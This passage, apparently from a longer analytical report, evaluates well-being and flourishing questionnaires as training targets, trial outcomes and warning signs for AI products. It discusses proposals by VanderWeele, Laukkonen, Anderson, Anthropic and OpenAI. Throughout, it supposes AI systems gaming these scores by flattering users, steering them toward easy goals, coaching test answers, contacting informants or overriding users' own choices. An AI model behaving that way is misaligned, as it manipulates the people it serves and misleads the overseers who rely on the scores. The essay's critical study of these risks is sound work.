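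Scores for motives and goals can rise without any change in what people do. After enough talk about becoming his best self, someone who plays phone games all evening may report on the HEMA that he does it to grow. He would also score points for intense involvement on Waterman's questionnaire. An AI could raise attainment scores on the Aspiration Index by steering people towards goals they have nearly reached. It could also reduce autonomy frustration by encouraging a father to drop every duty that feels like pressure, including collecting his daughter from school.

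Developers can also get a better result by asking people right after a chat, since Kirk and colleagues' participants briefly felt better then. Tests and informants are harder to influence, but an AI could still drill pupils on the expected questions or write to the informant, as in Greta's case.

### Flourishing scores in trials

VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, want developers and universities to evaluate AI products formally, ideally in randomized trials, and suggest VanderWeele's twelve questions as an outcome. They think some products, such as travel planners, help or do little harm, while others, such as companion chatbots, probably harm people and should be discontinued. A third group helps up to a point. For example, an autistic child might practise conversation with an AI but should then move on to people. Trials of this third group would have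 to compare different amounts of use, because comparing use with no use could miss the point at which the benefit turns into harm.

Their main argument is close to Aristotle's view. They think most of AI's benefits are instrumental, while many of its dangers affect parts of flourishing itself. In their view, people who hand over their reasoning, creative work or relationships give up part of a good life. But none of the twelve questions is about reasoning or creative work. In a trial that used only these questions, participants could stop thinking for themselves without the researchers noticing. Researchers would have to add a test that participants take without AI, and report the six area scores separately, as VanderWeele advises.

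VanderWeele and Teubner also acknowledge that it is hard to measure how companion chatbots affect people who don't use them. If half the pupils in a school spend their evenings with chatbots, the other half have fewer friends to call. A trial that compares the two halves might find little difference because both are worse off. Researchers could deal with this by randomly assigning whole schools.

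A more serious problem is that they want flourishing measures to guide the design of AI as well as its evaluation. They would like developers to train models to direct people towards the six areas, and welcome benchmarks for both purposes. But a developer who trains on a benchmark can't learn much from testing on it afterwards, so the independent researchers should choose their own outcomes and keep the developer from training on them. VanderWeele declares a financial interest. He receives consulting fees from Gloo, which directed the Flourishing AI Benchmark, and Harvard shares revenue from a licence agreement with Gloo.

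The choice of areas is also less settled than a fixed questionnaire suggests. Teubner's *AI and Flourishing Initiative* describes a Harvard project he helps lead. The project covers six different dimensions, including planetary and community well-being, but neither happiness nor character is a separate dimension.

### Flourishing that users define for themselves

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written in part by employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively support flourishing and not only avoid harm. It proposes that this support be "user-authored", with people and communities deciding what their AI should help them become, rather than based on a fixed list. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a person authorizes an AI to hold them to their own long-term goals, from imposing those goals on them. It also argues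 that someone who wants an AI that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

People might choose from a market of add-ons for a general AI model. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a parent buying a homeschooling package from an educational charity. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to align with the Communist Party's core socialist values.

They warn that flourishing "cannot be collapsed into a single reward signal", and that an AI that optimizes one proxy, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the life it should serve. A good life can include struggle and moral conflict, which would lower most scores. Yet they propose using immediate changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness as proxies for future well-being, because developers need feedback sooner than long studies can provide it. Tracking these three scores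 is better than tracking one, but an AI can still inflate them all. The early scores may also be wrong, since in Zhao and colleagues' trial autonomy and competence rose only afterwards.

Another of their proposals, "scaffolded success", is more promising. An AI succeeds in this sense if it helps a user finish a task and also teaches them to do it alone, or at least to supervise it expertly. A researcher can test this by taking the AI away and seeing what the user can do, so scaffolded success measures activity.

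Letting users define flourishing departs from Aristotle, who thought people could be badly wrong about which ends are worth having. Victor could choose a life plan centred on fraud. Laukkonen and colleagues would rule that out with safety limits, but those limits would not help someone who sincerely wants nothing more than to be left alone with a screen. Even so, for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people, accepting some users' mistaken ideas of flourishing may be better than imposing its own.

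Anderson and colleagues take a position in between. They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the AI acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach who challenges them, and could overrule it at any time. Three of the four researchers now lead Florea AI, a three-year project with US$3.6 million from the Templeton Foundation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*, the team will develop ways to design conversational AI and evaluate its psychological effects on people.

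### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character it should have. The constitution tells Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it against their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

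This passage describes how a good friend behaves without setting a score for Claude to raise. That partly protects it from the problem with mood and activity, but Askell and colleagues also want people to leave "feeling better off". If Anthropic turned that aim into a rating at the end of each chat, the rating would reward the flattery that the rest of the passage forbids.

OpenAI puts more weight on what users ask for. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values that the Model Spec, a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, has followed since October 2026. The foundational value is faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Agency is closer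 to Aristotle's idea of flourishing than satisfaction is, although this value concerns the ability to act more than acting well.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) stated that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It also committed the company to optimizing answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This probably still describes OpenAI's approach, since Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

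Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as intended. Their documents are therefore evidence of the companies' aims, and only a trial can show how the models affect users.

### The case for tracking no score

OpenAI's approach suggests that an AI need not track anyone's well-being. It could help people do what they say they want, within limits that protect others. OpenAI argues that if a model chose which instructions to follow by its own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In its example, a model asked to write a business plan for a tobacco company should do so without first demanding an ethical justification.

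Another reason to avoid scores is that many worthwhile projects lower them. Suppose Halima is studying for a law exam while working nights. She is tired, often anxious and rarely sees her friends. An AI trained to raise her well-being score over the next three months might talk her out of the exam. An AI that serves her stated aims would help her study, perhaps mention once that she seems short of sleep, and leave the decision to her. Aristotle would say that weighing the exam against her rest and friendships takes practical wisdom, which Halima doesn't exercise if the AI does the weighing for her.

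But people's requests are a poor guide to what they want in the long run. Greta might ask for a cutting reply to her sister and regret sending it. An AI can account for this without a well-being score by asking what she hopes will happen next. Anderson and colleagues raise a harder objection, which is that a company that doesn't measure well-being still tracks something, usually ratings and time spent, and these measures shape people's lives without anyone checking how.

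The AI should be kept separate from its evaluation. While Halima is talking to the AI, it needs to know her aims and be sensible and honest about how to serve them, but it doesn't need a well-being score. The company and the public do need to know whether thousands of people like Halima are becoming lonelier or less skilled, and they can learn that from independent trials with volunteers.

### Consent and guessing scores from conversations

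People should be able to agree to one use of their answers and refuse another. Halima may like answering a few questions each month about her purpose in life but not want her answers used to train the next model or shared with her employer. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that critics see long-term measurement as noisy and a risk to privacy. They answer that companies should collect as little as possible, and only from people who opt in. They also admit that defaults and labels can steer people even when they are free to refuse. Informants, such as Greta's sister, also have to give their own consent.

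Voluntary measurement makes the data less representative. That is a price worth paying, but researchers have to allow for it.

An AI could estimate people's scores from what they type instead of using the surveys. Some proposals come close to this. Laukkonen and colleagues want an AI to keep track of a user's goals, values and growth in its memory. Anderson and colleagues want it to watch for patterns such as constant requests for reassurance, growing distress, lost sleep or reliance on the AI for ordinary decisions. The AI might then slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. According to Newsroom America, the new Model Spec also explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences.

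An AI needs to work out what a user means by a request in order to help, but estimating how well the user is living is a psychological assessment, which someone asking for a recipe has not agreed to. The estimate would also be unreliable, because people bring their troubles to a chatbot and rarely mention their good days. A widower who talks to it only about his grief may seem to be doing far worse than he is. The AI's own behavior also affects the evidence, since users it flatters will write more contented messages.

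An AI can still respond to what people tell it without scoring their well-being. If a user mentions that he hasn't slept for three days, the AI can say something about it, as any decent acquaintance would.

### When items mean different things

An AI used in many countries could pressure people to conform to a questionnaire's cultural bias. Suppose Minh always consults his grandmother before changing jobs, because he respects her and values her advice. This habit lowers his score on Ryff's autonomy scale, though not on Chen and colleagues' scale. An AI trained to raise Ryff scores might encourage him to stop consulting her.

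Laukkonen and colleagues point out that autonomy, happiness, duty and family obligation mean different things in different societies. Confucian thinkers emphasize harmony and obligations to others, and Buddhists see flourishing as freedom from craving. A single scale can't be neutral between these views, even if it is translated more carefully. VanderWeele and Teubner think much of flourishing is universal but ask for more research outside Western and wealthy countries.

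The risk from cultural differences is smallest when users choose the questions, since they can drop any that make no sense to them. Trials can limit it by comparing people within one country. Warning signs need a little more care, because a fixed cutoff that suited Americans would flag far too many people in Japan, where average scores are lower. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones avoids most of this problem.

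### A verdict on each measure

The table applies these arguments to the main instruments and to three other kinds of evidence that a developer might consider. A "Yes" holds only if people have consented and whoever uses the measure also makes the check in the last column.

| Measure | Target for training | Outcome in a trial | Warning sign | Prompt for reflection | Check to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
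| Ryff's scales | No: flattery raises self-acceptance | Yes, as six separate scores | Yes, for a lasting fall in purpose or relationships | Yes: the growth items raise good questions | See how people manage without the AI |
| Waterman's questionnaire | No: any absorbing pastime raises it | Only as an extra, and with young adults | Weak: one total hides what changed | Yes, for someone choosing work or study | Find out what the activities are and whom they affect |
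| Need satisfaction and frustration scale | No: an AI companion can raise relatedness | Yes, with frustration as a separate score | Yes: rising frustration goes with depressive symptoms | Yes: it points to a particular need | Count time with other people and test skills |
| HEMA | No: only people's words need change | Limited: it covers aims, not results | Weak: motives can shift for good reasons | Yes, and this is its best use | Compare the answers with how the week went |
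| Aspiration Index | No: the AI could steer people to easy goals | Yes, over a year or more | Weak: goals change slowly | Yes, with importance next to attainment | Look for outside evidence of attainment |
| Mental Health Continuum | No: small gains near the cut-off count most | Yes, using averages and not categories | Yes: it covers the past month | Limited: "languishing" can sound like a diagnosis | Ask about bereavement and offer human help |
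| Diener's Flourishing Scale | No: praise raises it | Limited: eight broad items in one total | Weak, for the same reason | Yes, especially on contributing to others | Ask the people who should have benefited |
| PERMA-Profiler | No: absorption in the app counts as engagement | Yes, with a score for each element | Yes, for loneliness and negative feelings | Yes: users can pick one element | Ask what people were engaged in |
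| VanderWeele's index | No: contentment can hide bad conduct | Yes, as six separate scores | Yes, against a person's own earlier answers | Yes, if users treat the character items as questions and not grades | Add reports of conduct and a reasoning test |
| Riverside Eudaimonia Scale | No: praise makes people overrate their talents | Yes, as an extra, since it leaves out mood | Weak: people rarely lose attainments quickly | Yes: it shows what someone has left undone | Compare some claims with records |
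| Life satisfaction and mood | No: these are the easiest to raise | Yes, but never alone | Yes, with many false alarms | Yes, if the user finds it helpful | Ask again weeks after the last chat |
| Informant reports | No: the AI could write to the informants | Yes: they are some of the best evidence of conduct | Rarely: regular reports amount to surveillance | Yes, if the user asks a friend directly | Get informants' consent and use several |
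| Skill tests without AI | Perhaps, for a tutor whose pupil wants to learn | Yes, for any product that does people's work | Yes, for skills the person wants to keep | Yes: the result may surprise them | Use unfamiliar problems and test again months later |
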